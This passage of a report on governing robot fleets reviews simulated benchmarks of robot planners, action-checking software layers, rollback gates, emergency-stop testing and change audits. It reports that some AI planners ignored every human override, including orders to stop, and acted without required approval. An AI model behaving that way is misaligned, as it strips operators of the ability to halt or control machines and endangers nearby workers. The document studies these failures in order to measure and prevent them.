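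| Dimension | What the test checks | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Does the robot use only the abilities it may use at that moment? | Yes |
| Drift in running conditions | Does it notice when a sensor degrades or messages slow down? | Yes |
| Recovery | Does it handle a failure safely, and call for help only when necessary? | Yes |
| Validity of rules across settings | Do its rules still work at another site or on another robot? | No |
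| Upgrade safety | Does it notice a changed version and obey the new permissions? | Yes |
| Override delay | How quickly does it obey a person who intervenes? | Yes |
| Completeness of the audit trail | Does the log show who authorised what? | Only within the other tests |

These scores can differ from task success, as a worked example shows. A kitchen robot has to fetch a mug it can't see. The mug might be in a cupboard that the robot needs a supervisor's approval to open. One robot opens the cupboard without approval, finds the mug and completes the task. One of its four actions was unauthorised, so its unauthorised rate is 0.25, and its log lacks an entry for the permission check, so its audit trail scores 0.6 out of 1. Another robot asks first, waits 1.2 seconds for approval and then opens the cupboard. It also completes the task, but its unauthorised rate is 0 and its audit trail scores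 1.

Qin and colleagues ran four planning programs through 125 scenarios. Two are simplified imitations of the published designs SayCan and Code as Policies. The third plans only for task success, and the fourth is the same planner with added checks on permissions, versions and overrides.

| Planner | Tasks completed | Upgrades noticed | Overrides obeyed | Overall governance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
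| SayCan-style | 89.6% | 68% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Task success only | 89.6% | 40% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Code as Policies-style | 88.0% | 40% | 40% | 0.64 |
| Task success with checks | 69.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.94 |

Qin and colleagues also describe a fleet track for the benchmark and two more elaborate systems, one of them for fleets, but they did not run any of the three. The fleet track covers situations such as robots running mixed versions.

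The overall score averages four groups of measures, so it can be high despite serious failures. The SayCan-style planner scored 0.72 although it ignored every override and logged none of its permission decisions. The delay measure is even more misleading, because the two planners that ignored every override have the best possible average delay, 0.000, while the planner that obeyed them all has 0.500. An operator who measures how fast robots obey a command should count an ignored command as a failure, not as a delay of zero.

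Task success was 20 percentage points lower with the checks, but nearly half of that difference comes from the override scenarios, in which the planner with checks finished 52 per cent of its tasks and the planner without them finished all of them. Some overrides were orders to stop, so a robot could finish the task by disobeying.

All four planners scored at least 0.997 on recovery, and Qin and colleagues concede that the scenarios were too easy. They also wrote the rules that define a correct answer, and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in service.

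### Software that checks every action

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues tested a layer of software between a robot's planner and its motors. The layer checks each requested action against the robot's permissions and the site's rules, and can reduce its speed or force. It then monitors the movement and can pause it, start a recovery or request human input. The layer blocked 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, but two simpler filters blocked the same share, so the case for the extra software depends on what it does after an action has started.

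The trials used a simulated arm on a mobile base at four types of site. In half of the trials, the robot attempted something unauthorised. In the rest, an authorised action went wrong after it began, for instance because the arm pushed too hard or a person came too close. The layer detected 61.3 per cent of these violations. The two filters detected none, because they stop checking once an action begins. The layer also recovered from 90.7 per cent of failures, compared with 33.4 per cent for a robot without any checks. Its attempts to return to an earlier safe state, which Qin and colleagues also call rollback, succeeded only 53.3 per cent of the time, partly because some actions can't be reversed.

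The detection rate mostly reflects numbers that the researchers chose. They gave each type of site a sensitivity of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, which is the probability that the software detects a violation when it checks. The average is 0.6, close to the 61.3 per cent detection rate they measured. When they set the sensitivity to 1 everywhere, detection rose to 96.4 per cent. The experiment shows that the layer responds properly once it detects a violation, but not how often a warehouse robot would detect one.

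The layer detected only 24.8 per cent of the people who came too close, because it checked for them only at sites marked as shared with people. In a warehouse with the same setting, it would miss a contractor who walked into a robots-only aisle, which is a good reason to leave detecting people to the safety scanner.

### A safety check that stopped the work

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a robot whose skill fails can retry, switch to another skill or abort safely, but reports that the released code contains none of these recovery paths. Two of the three planned training methods had also never run. The researchers found this by reading the code, because no test result had pointed to it. An operator who relies on a supplier's diagram of a rollback system could likewise be counting on functions that are missing from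 the code.

The code did contain a safety check, which removed 98 to 100 per cent of rule violations on five single-arm tasks. It did this by replacing nearly all of the robot's commands with zeros. Someone had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the workspace, so the check kept the arm from moving. A wiring error in an earlier evaluation had also made the software check a point the arm never occupied. A count of violations couldn't reveal either mistake, since a robot that hardly moves breaks few rules. No task succeeded with the check on, but this is weak evidence against the check, because only one task had succeeded beforehand, and only once in 50 attempts.

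Qin and colleagues conclude from this that a test should show both that the safety mechanism acted and that the robot still does its job. They also conclude that engineers should try the mechanism on a movement known to be good before they try to defeat it. In a warehouse, that could mean driving a robot along its normal route before testing whether the mechanism keeps it out of a blocked zone.

The same paper's figures on releases are more useful. A gate compared each retrained version with the current one and blocked it if its average score was more than 10 per cent lower. It blocked all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately damaged, but the damage was severe enough to make this almost certain. It also blocked 22.5 per cent of the undamaged versions, some of which may have been worse by chance. In a separate test without the gate, an automatic rollback was set to start when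 performance fell more than 15 per cent below its recent median. It caught nine of the 12 damaged versions. The three it missed were all in one run, in which performance fell by 6 to 13 per cent, too little to trigger a rollback.

One research group wrote all three papers and ran the upgrade experiment described earlier, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation. All the experiments were simulated. The paper on skill versions is the most convincing because the researchers published results that counted against their own design.

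### Tests on the warehouse floor

In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a test panel pressed the emergency stop buttons of real robots, and the robots stopped immediately, though one successful press shows only that a button worked that day. In the panel's safety tests, a park-cleaning robot also failed to detect the leg of a charcoal grill.

A broken stop button can go unnoticed until somebody needs it. If hidden faults occur at a rate *λ* per year and staff test every *T* years, a button is broken for about *λT*/2 of the time, because a fault appears on average halfway between two tests. Suppose one button in 50 develops such a fault each year. With yearly tests, an average of about three of the hypothetical fleet's 300 robots would have a broken button at any moment, compared with 0.25 with monthly tests. At two minutes per robot, each monthly round would take ten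 hours. Staff should press the button while the robot is moving with a normal load, measure the stopping distance, and check that releasing the button doesn't restart the robot.

Rehearsing a rollback takes more planning. Twice a year, each site could return five robots to the previous software version, run them in an empty aisle and then update them again. If the robots' software has to match the fleet manager's, the site needs a test copy of the fleet manager or a planned closure. Some rehearsals should take place at night without the usual technician, because a rehearsal led by the most experienced person mainly tests that person's skill.

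An audit of site exceptions needs to check both the records and the warehouse floor. An auditor from another warehouse picks a few recorded exceptions, walks to the aisles concerned and checks that the conditions for each exception still hold. The auditor then looks around the floor for departures from the rules and asks to see their records, because checking only the records would miss exceptions that nobody wrote down.

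Chemical plants have to audit their change procedures too. OSHA's rule requires employers to check their compliance at least every three years, with at least one auditor who knows the process, and to document that they have corrected each deficiency. Foran's *CSB Bulletin Says 'Managing Change' Is Essential to Safety* lists periodic audits of the programme's effectiveness among the US Chemical Safety Board's recommendations. In the bulletin itself, *Management of Change* (2001), the Board also says that the procedure should cover deviations during operation as well as planned changes.

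In 1998, a fire at an Equilon refinery killed six workers after a supervisor and operators worked out a new way to empty a drum. According to CSB, the fairly cool bottom flange misled them into thinking that the contents were cool too. An audit that sampled only formal change requests would have missed a decision like this. *The Role of Management of Change in Incident Root Cause Analysis* points out that incomplete records also hamper the inquiry afterwards, because investigators have to rely on more subjective sources.

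Staff can also ignore a procedure that exists, as they did with the password rule for bypasses at the Bayer plant. Accident reports can't show how common this is, because investigators mostly visit plants where something has gone wrong. An operator therefore has to measure how often its own staff skip the procedure.

### Six measures for 300 robots

The results below are invented, for one quarter in the hypothetical fleet, except that the rollback times cover a year.

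| Measure | Definition | Result | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes approved in advance | Share of all changes found on robots and fleet managers that had an approved request beforehand | 379 of 412 (92%) | File one vague request that covers everything |
| Version match | Share of all robots whose full reported state matches the approved record | 282 of 300 (94%) | Leave out robots that are offline, or edit the record to match the robot |
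| Time to restore | Time from the decision to roll back until every affected robot is cleared to work on the old version | Median 115 minutes, longest 610 | Rehearse only on quiet weekdays |
| Expired exceptions | Exceptions still in use after their end date | 3 of 26 open | Renew everything, or set distant end dates |
| Faulty requests caught | Share of deliberately flawed change requests that reviewers refuse | 17 of 20 (85%) | Refuse nearly every request |
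| Working emergency stops | Share of all robots that were tested on time and stopped within the permitted distance | 289 of 300 (96%) | Test robots that are empty or moving slowly |

The denominator should include robots that sent no report. Twelve sent none on the night of the version check, and leaving them out would raise the match to 282 of 288, or 98 per cent. But a robot that has not reported for a week is among the most likely to have the wrong version. The operator should also count how often somebody changed the approved record after a mismatch.

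The four rollback rehearsals took 95, 105, 125 and 610 minutes. The longest took place at night, when nobody on site could get the manufacturer's permission to downgrade, although the contract guaranteed it within four hours. The median is only 115 minutes, so the operator should also report the longest time. Someone outside the site should choose the rehearsal dates.

For the faulty requests, a colleague might submit a map with a missing zone or a control model without test results. The colleague keeps a sealed list of these requests and withdraws any approved ones before they reach a robot. Reviewers who refused everything would score 100 per cent, so the operator also needs to measure the share of sound requests they refused, which here was 6 of 60, or 10 per cent. Reviewers caught 17 of the 20 faulty requests, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between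 62 and 97 per cent. Ranking six sites on three or four requests each would therefore be meaningless.

The number of expired exceptions is the easiest measure to improve without making anyone safer, particularly if a site manager's bonus depends on it. The manager can lower the number by renewing exceptions, so it helps to count renewals too. If 8 of the 26 open exceptions have already been renewed twice, those eight deserve more attention than an exception that expired yesterday.

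The operator shouldn't combine the six results into one score. Eleven robots are missing from the emergency stop figure because staff hadn't tested nine of them on time and the other two had failed to stop within the permitted distance. The operator should park those two the same day, however good the other five results look.
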